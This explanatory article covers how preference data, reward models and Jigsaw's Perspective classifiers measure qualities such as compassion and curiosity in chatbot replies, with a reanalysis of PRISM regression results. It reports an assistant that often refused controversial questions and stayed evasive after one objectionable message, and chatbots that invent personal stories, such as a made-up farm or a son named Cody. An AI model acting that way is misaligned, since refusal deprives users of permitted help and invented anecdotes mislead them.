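# How human raters score respect, compassion, curiosity, nuance and personal stories in language-model replies

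## What raters are asked about a model's reply, and how the answers are used

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. A person reads one or more of a language model's replies to the same message and marks which is better or how good each one is. These records are called preference data, and the people who supply them, whether paid annotators, study participants or ordinary users, are called raters. Raters usually judge a reply as a whole, which includes its manner as well as its content, such as how compassionate or respectful it is and how many questions it asks. Researchers study which of these qualities raise or lower raters' judgements, because a model trained on those judgements learns the manner along with the content.

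In an invented example, a student writes to a chatbot: "My dog died on Tuesday and I have an exam on Friday. Should I ask to postpone it?" Reply A is compassionate: "I'm so sorry about your dog. Losing a companion hurts, and it makes sense that studying feels impossible right now. Be gentle with yourself this week, and ask for more time if you need it." Reply B is dry but better reasoned: "Check the rules first, since some courses postpone only for illness or a death in the family. A later date could also land next to your other exams. Write to the course office today; asking commits you to nothing."

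A rater could give each reply an overall score on a slider from 1 to 100, say 62 for A and 74 for B, which makes B the top pick. Or the rater could simply choose B, but that gives researchers less information because it doesn't show whether A came close or seemed useless. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a collection of rated conversations between about 1,500 people and 21 language models, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a slider partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that sliders have a drawback. Scoring a reply takes more thought than picking a winner, so the scores are noisier, and two raters who like a reply equally may score it differently, one giving it 74 and the other 60.

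### From choices to a reward model

No developer can put a person in front of every reply that a chatbot writes during training. So the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes in a message and a reply and puts out one number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

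$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the compassionate reply (A) a reward of 1.2 and the dry one (B) 2.0. Then r_B − r_A is 0.8, exp(0.8) is about 2.23, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 2.23), or 31%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 102.0 would give the same 31%.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.31 that a rater will pick A over B. If the rater picks A, training raises A's reward and lowers B's in proportion to the shortfall of 0.69. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's in proportion to 0.31. When 31 of 100 raters pick A, these adjustments cancel (31 × 0.69 = 69 × 0.31), so the gap between the two rewards stays at ln(69/31), or about 0.8,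 which reflects how the raters split.

Choices among more than two replies can also be converted into pairs. When a rater picks one reply out of four, the choice becomes three pairs, each comparing the chosen reply with one of the rejected ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used this conversion in some of its training experiments.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the formula on reward models they trained at the AI company Anthropic. At each size of gap, they compared the formula's prediction with how often the reward model agreed with the rater. The formula was very accurate for reward models trained only on choices about helpfulness. Those also trained on choices about harm agreed with raters slightly more often than the formula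 predicted. These results held within the range of scores they studied, but they found significant failures when they trained chatbots toward much higher rewards.

The last step is to train the chatbot against the reward model, so that replies with high rewards become more likely. With a gap of 0.8 in B's favour, the student's chatbot will produce more replies like B, but it is unclear which of B's features they will share. The raters may have valued the tip about course rules, the absence of sympathy or the firm last sentence, and the reward is a single number that doesn't record the reason.

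*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Bai and colleagues, reports that crowdworkers who were asked about harm had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. As an unintended result, the assistant often refused controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message.

Some of the information raters give is also lost before it reaches the dataset. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. A rater who mildly prefers reply B therefore counts as much as one who finds it heartless. People also disagreed about what "better" meant. When Anthropic's researchers judged the same pairs as the crowdworkers, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

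### Three ways to learn how a quality is valued

If raters prefer reply B to reply A, researchers can't tell from that alone whether A's compassion helped or hurt it, because A may have lost for other reasons. They have tried to estimate the value of a single quality in three ways.

Researchers can have raters score the quality itself, which gives a direct attribute rating. A rater might give reply A 90 for compassion and reply B 20. These scores measure how compassionate each reply seems to the rater, but not whether the rater wants compassion; for that, the researcher also needs an overall score. People who like something tend to rate it higher on everything, a habit psychologists call the halo effect, so a compassion score may partly reflect how much the rater liked the reply overall. Asking about compassion may also lead a rater who had been thinking only about exam rules to look for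 it.

PRISM includes ratings of this sort for other qualities, such as how well written a reply was, and Kirk and colleagues found them bunched toward the top of the scale. This is partly because participants rated only the reply they had already scored highest. In the student's case, a researcher would therefore learn how B did on each quality but nothing about A.

A researcher can instead ask raters only for overall scores or choices, and have a program assess a quality such as compassion afterwards. The program, called a classifier, gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that readers would see the quality in it. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, took PRISM's overall scores, added classifier scores for each reply, and fitted regressions that estimate how the overall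 score changes with one quality while the other measured qualities stay fixed. The raters never learn which quality is under study, so they cannot adjust their scores or choices to it. The method also works on existing data collected for another purpose.

This method can adjust only for attributes that were measured. Reply A is kind but gives little advice. If that is common among kind replies in a dataset, kindness will look unpopular unless the regression includes something that stands in for advice. Kyrychenko and colleagues include a score for reasoning and nuance, which should capture part of the difference, but no score for whether a reply is correct. Raters may also favor a reply because it is longer, so PRISM's designers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. The classifier's assessment of a text may also differ from that of the rater who scored it.

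Ties can also make the method less informative. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) grades replies for agreeability in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. In the English part, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the other reply in 16.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in 67.8%. The chosen reply was the single most agreeable of the four in only 4.8% of cases, but because so many replies tied, this low figure doesn't show that raters disfavoured agreeable replies.

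The third way is to have raters explain their choices. Someone who picked A may write that it was kind without being asked about kindness. But people do not always know what influenced them, or do not write it down. A rater may prefer A because its first sentence was kind, then explain that A was "more helpful". A researcher who counts mentions of compassion will miss that rater.

PRISM gives some grounds for caution about raters' stated reasons for choosing a reply. Its participants scored statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", and these scores closely followed their scores for how well written the reply was. The same held for the other qualities except safety. Both sets of scores were only weakly related to what the same people had called important in a survey before the conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the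 task design may explain this weak relation. It also seems possible that people who have to say why they chose a reply mostly repeat what was good about it.

All of these methods depend on which replies the rater sees. Zhang and colleagues collected sets of four replies to everyday prompts from a range of language models, each set from one model, and found that on average only 15% of sets contained a reply that leaned toward traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values, the share rose to 60%. The way the replies were generated also affected training. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn replies to PRISM's prompts expressed a target value hardly more than before, while models fine-tuned on deliberately varied replies beat their untuned versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

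Their experiments did not measure whether replies vary as little in compassion or curiosity as they do in values, but the same reasoning applies. If all four replies to the student open with condolences, a rater's choice among them can't show how much the rater values condolences.

### The qualities by name

Much of the research that uses classifiers relies on one set of definitions from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that launched a free service named Perspective API in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, the service predicts how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment, and was intended for moderators of comment sections. Its main score is for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw later added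 experimental scores for seven qualities that it links to constructive conversation and calls bridging attributes. The table paraphrases the definitions of these attributes given by Kyrychenko and colleagues, and includes an example of each that could appear in a reply to the student.

| Quality | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | The writer points to interests, motives or an outlook in common with another person or group | "We both want you to pass this course." |
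| Compassion | The writer recognises what others feel and responds with concern, empathy or support | "I'm so sorry about your dog." |
| Curiosity | The writer asks for clarification, or asks a follow-up question, to understand a person or idea better | "How far had you got with revising?" |
| Nuance | The writer brings in several points of view, to fill out the picture or add useful context | "Postponing gives you time, though some people prefer to get it over with." |
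| Personal story | The writer supports a claim with a personal experience or story | "When my cat died, I sat the exam anyway and regretted it." |
| Reasoning | The writer makes specific or well-argued points that add to understanding, without disrespect or provocation | "Write today, because the office may need notice." |
| Respect | The writer shows deference or appreciation, or acknowledges another person's validity | "It makes sense that studying feels impossible." |
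| Toxicity | The comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive people out of the discussion | "It was a dog. Grow up." |

A classifier score is the probability that readers would see a quality in the text. A score of 0.9 for compassion means that readers would very likely see compassion in the reply, but that reply is not necessarily more compassionate than one that scores 0.7. The qualities also overlap. For example, the definition of reasoning excludes disrespect. Reply B would probably score high on both reasoning and nuance, largely because of the same sentences. In PRISM, these two scores were so closely correlated that Kyrychenko and colleagues merged them into one.

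The definitions also suit messages between people better than chatbot replies. A chatbot that offers the table's personal story about losing a cat has made it up, so a rater who marks the reply down may be objecting to the falsehood rather than to personal stories. In their instructions to raters, Bai and colleagues give an example in which the assistant answers a question about pets by describing its family's farm and its son Cody's expertise. They call the reply misleading and dishonest.

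### What the main datasets ask

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, raters had to check whether the finished models' outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Kindness and respect were not separate headings. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. A much more helpful output could still be rated higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, such as therapy or legal advice.

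Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" means, but they also linked to a page of longer guidance, much of it about manner. According to this page, helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve empathy and understanding, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer without irrelevant questions. The student with the dead dog has both a personal situation and a practical question, so two conscientious raters could follow the guidance and make opposite choices. The page also criticises a friendly reply that asks a pet owner to describe the animals before giving any advice. If an analysis of this dataset found that raters dislike curious replies, the guidance would be part of the explanation.

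OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe, went further in prescribing a manner. Its guidelines asked contributors to make the assistant's replies polite, friendly and concise. Volunteers wrote most of the replies themselves, and other volunteers then ranked them. A variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure, merged conflicting rankings into one order. Volunteers also labelled single messages on five-point scales, one of which ran on politeness. A polite reply that ranks high in this dataset may have pleased the volunteers, or it may have followed the rules. (The project's labels for hateful and sexual content bear on toxicity, a separate matter.)

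In PRISM, by contrast, Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines about what makes a reply good. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told raters to rely solely on their own opinion and to disregard what the company might value. Such raters would be free to want sympathy in a reply to the student's message or to be irritated by it, so their choices reflect personal taste more than compliance with instructions.

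| Dataset | What the rater sees | What the rater does | Conversational qualities with a scale of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (Bai and colleagues) | Two replies at each turn | Picks the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task, the more harmful one | None, though the longer guidance mentions empathy, politeness and friendliness |
| OpenAssistant (Kilcher and colleagues) | Two or more replies to the same message | Ranks them; in other tasks, labels single messages | Politeness or rudeness, and humour |
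| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Up to four replies to the opening message, then two per turn | Places each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then rates the winner's qualities and the reasons for choosing it | No bridging attribute; the scales cover values, creativity, diversity, factuality, fluency, helpfulness and safety |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Four replies at each turn | Picks the one that best fits their own preferences, values and interests; explains the choice in writing for 44% of comparisons | None |

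Only one of the four, OpenAssistant, has a scale for anything close to respect, and none has one for compassion, curiosity or personal stories. Raters still mention these qualities when they can write freely. Zhang and colleagues quote a Community Alignment rater who liked a reply for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which sounds like nuance or perhaps respect. They also quote a PRISM participant who said of a conversation, "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth".

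## How software was built to detect respect, compassion, curiosity and nuance

The scores that Kyrychenko and colleagues added to PRISM come from classifiers that Jigsaw released as experimental through the Perspective API on 15 April 2024. Jigsaw meant them for comment sections and social media, where platforms tend to show people the posts that draw the most reactions and moderators can only remove the worst ones. With scores for compassion or nuance, a platform could rank comments by those qualities instead. *The AI That Could Heal a Divided Internet*, beSpacific's excerpt from Billy Perrigo's TIME article, attributes the classifiers to advances in large language models. Earlier classifiers needed millions of labelled examples to detect even simple forms of toxicity, whereas developers can adapt a large language model to detect a subtler quality at far lower cost.

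Jigsaw treats a score as the share of readers who would see the attribute in a comment. Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) quotes an example in which a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find "You are an idiot" toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as cited in the same news report, the attributes don't use context, so the scores stay the same even if a developer sends the earlier messages along with a comment. "I'm so sorry about your dog" therefore gets the same compassion score as a reply to a grieving student and as a reply to a request for a pancake recipe.

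### What the classifiers learned from

The fullest public account of the training is a November 2023 model card, a short fact sheet, covering classifiers for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories. It is reprinted in an appendix to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* by Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who all worked at Jigsaw. Jigsaw collected thousands of comments from several sources, including Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. Between 3 and 10 crowd workers read each comment and marked whether it had the quality. The label was the share who said yes, so a comment that 6 of 10 people found constructive got 0.6. Jigsaw then fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to predict this share from the text.

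Jigsaw tested the classifiers on labelled comments held back from training and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with the quality scores higher than a randomly chosen comment without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier for personal stories reached 0.957, the one for curiosity 0.873 and the one for constructiveness 0.857. These are good results, but news comments range from careful arguments to one-line insults. Chatbot replies are much more alike, so the classifiers may rank them less accurately.

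Constructiveness has almost the same definition as the attribute that Jigsaw later released as reasoning, so the two are probably versions of one classifier. Saltz and colleagues also explored compassion, nuance, similarity and respect, but they included only the three classifiers that performed best in their study and don't state how much worse the others were. No comparable account of the training text and labels appears to be public for compassion, respect, nuance or affinity. The card also predates the release by five months, and Jigsaw may have retrained the other classifiers in the meantime.

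### How far people agree about these qualities

A classifier trained on people's labels can also learn from their disagreements. The best public evidence of how much labellers disagree comes from the Bridging Benchmark Dataset, which Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues built with Jigsaw and described in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024). The team started with more than 20 concepts and tested them in two pilots on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. In each pilot, 40 people labelled over 200 posts, with about five people labelling each post. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot, which is not far above chance. After the team refined the definitions, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second pilot.

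It then settled on six qualities: four bridging attributes (reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion), moral outrage, and alienation, meaning language that treats opponents as inferior or as outsiders. The team took 11,973 comments from Civil Comments, which people had posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Because the six qualities are rare in such comments, the team first scored the comments with a proprietary model and used the scores to select a set in which the qualities were more common. Nobody labelled nuance, affinity or personal stories.

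This time the team hired annotators through a staffing agency, in two groups of four, to label the comments. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, where they labelled examples, discussed disagreements and helped revise the definitions. The definitions then stayed fixed, but a researcher met each group online every week to discuss difficult comments. New problems still came up weeks into the work. Compassion was hard to define, for example, because some people take it to mean seeing another person's point of view and others take it to mean sharing their feelings. The annotators also had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which left an average of at most two minutes to judge each comment on all six qualities.

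Alpha compares how often people disagree about the same comment with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the comments. Suppose 20% of all labels are "curious". Two labels drawn at random then differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If two annotators who read the same comment differ only 12% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.32, or 0.625, which matches the trained annotators' alpha for curiosity. With the same 20% share, the crowd's alpha of 0.193 would mean two people differ about 26% of the time.

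| Quality | Alpha, ordinary crowd labels | Alpha, trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Compassion (labelled "empathy") | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Reasoning (labelled "constructive") | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Respect | no comparison | 0.489 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

The improvement averages 0.248, but training may not account for all of it. The crowd labeled a different set of comments of similar size, and alpha depends on the comments as well as the annotators. If only 5% of labels were "curious", chance disagreement would be 9.5%, and annotators who differed 12% of the time would have an alpha below zero. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues saw a similar effect: agreement on compassion and reasoning dropped when a week's comments were mostly toxic. Selecting comments with more of each quality probably raised alpha.

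The annotators also had a lot in common. The seven who answered a survey all lived around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, and six described themselves as liberal. People who meet every week can also settle on conventions that outsiders wouldn't recognise, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha doesn't measure the quality of the labels. Users who rate chatbot replies haven't met to discuss what counts as curiosity, so the lower crowd figures may better indicate how much those users differ.

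Krippendorff's own rule of thumb asks for an alpha of 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and every figure in the table falls short. But alpha describes single labels, and Jigsaw trained its classifiers on averages, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's label, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k people:

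$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Given the crowd's alpha for curiosity, the average of 3 people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.42, and the average of 10 people's ratings about 0.71. This helps explain how the curiosity classifier could reach an AUC of 0.873 if its training labels were as inconsistent as the crowd's ratings.

### What the noise does to later findings

Kyrychenko and colleagues use the classifier scores as predictors in a regression, and noise in a predictor usually shrinks its coefficient. Suppose raters add 4 points to the overall score for each standard deviation of respect in a reply, and the classifier's random errors vary as much as respect does, so half of the variance in its scores is noise. The regression will then estimate an effect of about 2 points instead of 4. The estimate is the true effect multiplied by λ, the share of the variance in the scores that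 is not noise. Collecting more replies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

With several predictors, an effect can also move from one quality to another. Suppose the same raters don't care about compassion at all, but compassionate replies tend to be respectful, with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose too that the classifier measures compassion perfectly. The compassion score then contains information about respect that the noisy respect score misses, and the regression gives compassion credit for it. If β is the true effect of respect and ρ the correlation between the two qualities, the coefficients are:

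$$b_{\text{respect}} = \beta\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/\lambda-\rho^2} \qquad b_{\text{compassion}} = \beta\,\frac{\rho\,(1/\lambda-1)}{1/\lambda-\rho^2}$$

With β = 4, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the estimated coefficients are about 1.6 for respect and 1.5 for compassion. A reader would conclude that raters value both about equally, although in this example they value only respect.

A small coefficient for compassion could mean that raters hardly care about it or that the classifier hardly detects it. Kyrychenko and colleagues merged the reasoning and nuance scores, which were nearly duplicates, into one. This avoided splitting a shared effect between them, but we can't tell from the merged score which quality raters liked.

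The calculation assumes that errors are random, but a classifier often makes the same mistake on every reply with the same wording. If it counts any question as curiosity, then "Would you like me to draft the email?" will score as curious. If raters find that closing line tiresome, they will appear in the regression to dislike curiosity. Such errors can inflate a coefficient or reverse its sign.

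### Whether readers notice what the classifiers measure

Saltz and colleagues tested their three classifiers by showing 460 American news readers ten comments on a restaurant guide and ten on a political opinion piece, both from the New York Times. One group saw comments in the newspaper's own order. The others saw the ten comments that had scored highest for constructiveness, for curiosity or for personal stories. To measure respect, the researchers asked participants how confident they were that other commenters would treat them with respect if they posted a comment.

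On the political article, the average answer was 1.75 with the newspaper's order and 2.07 with the curiosity ranking, on a four-point scale where 1 means "not at all confident" and 2 means "not very confident". The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038, misprinted as 0.38 in the main text). The effect of the constructiveness ranking was close to significant (p = 0.08), but that of the personal-story ranking was not. On the restaurant article, no ranking significantly changed expected respect.

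This evidence is modest. The researchers tested eight outcomes, so one p-value of 0.038 is not very surprising, and across both articles together the ranking's effect on respect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The question was also about how readers expected others to treat them, and the researchers did not rank any comments with a respect classifier. But the curiosity ranking also made the political comments seem more informative and trustworthy, and readers expected less hostility from them. The curiosity classifier therefore seems likely to detect something that readers notice.

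The results differed between the restaurant article and the political one. People reading about restaurants wanted recommendations, and they found the curious comments less informative than the constructive ones or the personal stories. Ranking the restaurant comments by personal stories made them more informative than the newspaper's order did, but it had no significant effect on the political comments, where some readers took the stories for bias. Someone who asks a chatbot where to eat may also be impatient with questions. A single coefficient for curiosity for a whole dataset of conversations would average over such differences.

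The comments that ranked highest for constructiveness were usually longer than the rest. Some readers called them well thought out, but many found them tiring. In a dataset without PRISM's 50-word limit, a reasoning score may partly measure the reply's length.

### From news comments to chatbot replies

AI companies used the Perspective API on their models' output well before the bridging attributes existed. In an interview with Tech Brew (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman called it the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users. But researchers and Jigsaw itself acknowledged problems with such classifiers, according to *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, a Slashdot post by tedlistens about a Fast Company report. They worried that developers who rely on these classifiers to build language models could inherit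 their failures.

No published study appears to have compared the bridging attribute scores with people's labels on chatbot replies. The AUC figures and alphas all come from comments that people wrote to one another.

Personal stories are a problem because the classifier uses only the text, so it probably scores a chatbot's invented story about a cat as high as a true one. A reply can also score high when the chatbot isn't pretending to have a past, as when a user asks for a first-person scholarship essay about growing up on a farm. A rater who likes that reply is rewarding a good essay. If a study pools such essays with invented anecdotes, its coefficient for personal stories will mix ratings of honest work with ratings of false claims.

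To label respect, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators looked for courtesy toward views that differ from the author's own, and they tried to take account of what the author felt and intended. A chatbot that tells a student how to postpone an exam has expressed no view the student could disagree with. The classifier can then detect only polite wording, such as "That's a great question", and developers train chatbots to be polite to everyone. If nearly every reply scores high, the few low scores may come from refusals or abrupt factual answers, which raters could dislike for reasons unrelated to respect.

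Curiosity and compassion carry over to chatbots more easily, since a chatbot can ask a real follow-up question and acknowledge that someone is upset. But without the user's message, the classifier can't determine whether the user had already answered the chatbot's question.

A small study could check the software's scores directly. Several people could label a few hundred chatbot replies for each quality, with the user's message in view, and a researcher could compare their labels with the scores. The comparison would be most informative among replies to the same message, because raters choose between such replies.

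### The end of the Perspective API

Little time is left to run that check on the original classifiers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It said it would consider access requests only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers without existing access can no longer score new replies with the classifiers that Kyrychenko and colleagues used, and those with access can do so only until the end of the year.

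Even while the service is running, repeating a measurement may not give the same result. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that Jigsaw had retrained its toxicity model without version numbers or a record of changes. They cite a 2023 study in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The retraining also changed the order of 37 language models in a published toxicity ranking, although the models' outputs had not changed.

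Hartmann and colleagues also object that a whole field adopted one company's definition. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to annotators accepted either condition alone. Hartmann and colleagues also dispute Jigsaw's explanation that a score represents the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw's technical documentation describes scores as normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic, and they conclude that 0.8 doesn't correspond to any real level of agreement among people. They add that the service processed only the first 501 characters of a text. Most of PRISM's short replies would fit within that limit, but a typical chatbot answer would not.

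Their criticisms concern toxicity, the best-documented score. They concede that Perspective's faults are so visible partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. The bridging attributes ran on the same service, but Jigsaw gave them only one-sentence definitions and less documentation, so the same doubts apply to them at least as strongly. Researchers who used these scores should report the date they collected them, and preferably publish the scores.

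Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later researchers can compare new tools with Perspective. The datasets are mostly of toxic and hateful language, so the archive is of little use for studying compassion in chatbot replies. The alternatives they review also target harmful content. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories and can change without a change of name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of what to flag, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that people rarely track versions of those definitions.

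The Bridging Benchmark Dataset is public, so a researcher could also train an open classifier on it for reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion, and keep a copy of every version. The classifier would still learn from news comments, and it would need new labels for nuance, affinity and personal stories.

Many researchers will probably use a language-model judge, which is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for scoring text. *ProSocialAlign* (2025), a paper on steering a model's replies as it generates them, includes such instructions for what it calls sensitivity. The judge gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 for emotional awareness, compassion, kindness and attunement to feelings. It must ignore whether the reply is correct and cite particular words to justify the score. This avoids one weakness of Jigsaw's classifiers, because the judge's input includes the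 user's question. A researcher could also add rules for cases that Jigsaw's definitions don't cover, such as a rule that a first-person essay written on request doesn't count as a personal story.

The instructions call for a score with three decimals, but that precision doesn't show whether people would agree with the score. Hartmann and colleagues give no figures on how well such judges match human labels. They recommend human labels where possible, and ask researchers who use a judge to disclose its settings and instructions. The scoring could also be circular. Many judge models were trained on preference data, so they may give higher compassion scores to the kind of reply that raters tend to like, much as the halo effect can distort a person's scores.

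Software that replaces human annotators can reasonably be measured against how well the annotators agree with each other. On compassion, the trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.442 after weeks of practice. Software that agreed with each of them about that well on the same comments would be doing as well as another annotator, though its scores would still be noisy enough to shrink a coefficient estimated from them.

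## What the PRISM ratings show about respect, compassion, curiosity, nuance and personal stories

How much Kyrychenko and colleagues could learn from PRISM's overall scores depends on how its participants came to give them.

### How PRISM collected the ratings

Kirk and colleagues ran the study on Prolific from 22 November to 22 December 2023 and paid participants £9 an hour. Of the 1,500 people who filled in the opening survey, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations, two each of three types. In unguided conversations, people could write about anything. In values-guided conversations, they wrote about something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they wrote about something that people around them disagree on. Unguided conversations leaned toward recipes, travel and popular culture,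 values-guided ones toward relationships, job searches and religion, and controversy-guided ones toward abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

For each opening message, the software picked four of the 21 models at random and showed their replies without naming the models. Some participants saw fewer than four replies, because the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds. It also hid the number behind each slider position so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. From the second turn on, participants chose between two replies from the model they had scored highest. These replies were more alike than the opening ones, and their scores were closer.

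The scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100, which are the slider's left end, starting position and right end. Otherwise people used the slider fairly consistently. In 44 cases a participant received the same reply more than once, usually from two related models, and their scores for it differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

The replies differed from those of a present-day chatbot, partly because of the 50-word limit and partly because the researchers chose the models in October 2023. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 appeared alongside weaker models that had not been trained for conversation. One of these, Flan-T5, answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes". Two models from the German company Aleph Alpha answered a question about religion and killing with only a question mark, and the participant gave both a 1. A reply like that contains no reasoning or nuance, so the apparent preference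 for nuance may partly be a preference for getting any answer at all.

### Two regressions on the same replies

Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed 7,960 of these conversations, all in English, from 1,394 people: 3,093 unguided, 2,440 values-guided and 2,427 controversy-guided. They used the Perspective API on the first user message as well as on the replies, then fitted two regressions. One is a logistic regression for whether a reply was the top pick, where p is the probability that it was:

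$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_7 x_7 + u + v$$

Each x is a classifier score between 0 and 1, and each β is the coefficient for that quality. u accounts for the person and the conversation, and v accounts for the language model that wrote the reply. Without v, a popular model's habits would seem to raise ratings even if people liked the model for its accuracy. Including v made the regression for all the data predict much better, so which model wrote a reply mattered beyond the measured qualities.

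The other regression uses the same predictors to model the natural logarithm of the slider score. The predictors include toxicity, so the coefficients below hold it constant. "ns" marks estimates that are not significant at the paper's threshold.

| Quality of the reply | Coefficient for being the top pick | Coefficient for the log of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.036 | 1.217 |
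| Curiosity | 0.324 | −0.159 |
| Compassion | −0.097 (ns) | 0.176 |
| Affinity | 0.129 (ns) | −0.023 (ns) |
| Respect | −0.095 (ns) | −0.057 (ns) |
| Personal story | −0.441 | −0.650 |

In both regressions, reasoning and nuance were associated with better ratings, and personal stories were associated with worse ones. Respect and affinity made no clear difference overall. The results for curiosity and compassion are harder to interpret. Curious replies won more often but had lower scores, while compassionate replies had higher scores but didn't win more often.

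The paper by Kyrychenko and colleagues is a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version appears to exist. In March 2026, the computer science bibliography dblp listed only the preprint. This matters here because some of the paper's statistics need correcting.

### What the coefficients amount to

Kyrychenko and colleagues write that a 10% increase in reasoning and nuance raises a reply's odds of being the top pick by 18.18%. They get this figure by taking a tenth of exp(1.036) − 1, or 181.8%, which is the increase in the odds when the quality goes from 0 to 1. But the effect compounds, so a rise of 0.1 produces less than a tenth of that increase. The correct figure is exp(0.1036) − 1, or 10.9%.

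The same mistake affects every percentage in the paper's two main analyses, exaggerating the positive effects and understating the negative ones. The table compares the published percentages with figures recalculated from the published coefficients.

| Effect of a rise of 0.1 | Odds of top pick, published | Recalculated | Score, published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +18.18% | +10.9% | +23.77% | +12.9% |
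| Curiosity | +3.83% | +3.3% | −1.47% | −1.6% |
| Compassion | not given | −1.0% (ns) | +1.92% | +1.8% |
| Personal story | −3.57% | −4.3% | −4.78% | −6.3% |

Suppose a reply has a 25% chance of being the top pick among four, and a typical score of 60. With 0.1 more reasoning and nuance, its chance rises to 27% and its score to about 68. From the same score of 60, 0.1 more compassion raises the score only to about 61, and 0.1 more personal story lowers it to about 56. The effect of compassion is statistically clear but small, and most PRISM users would not notice a one-point difference on a slider without numbers.

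A rise of 0.1 may also be common for one quality and rare for another. If nearly all replies score between 0 and 0.1 for personal story, a rise of 0.1 spans the usual range. To rank the qualities by importance, we would have to multiply each coefficient by how much that quality varies in PRISM.

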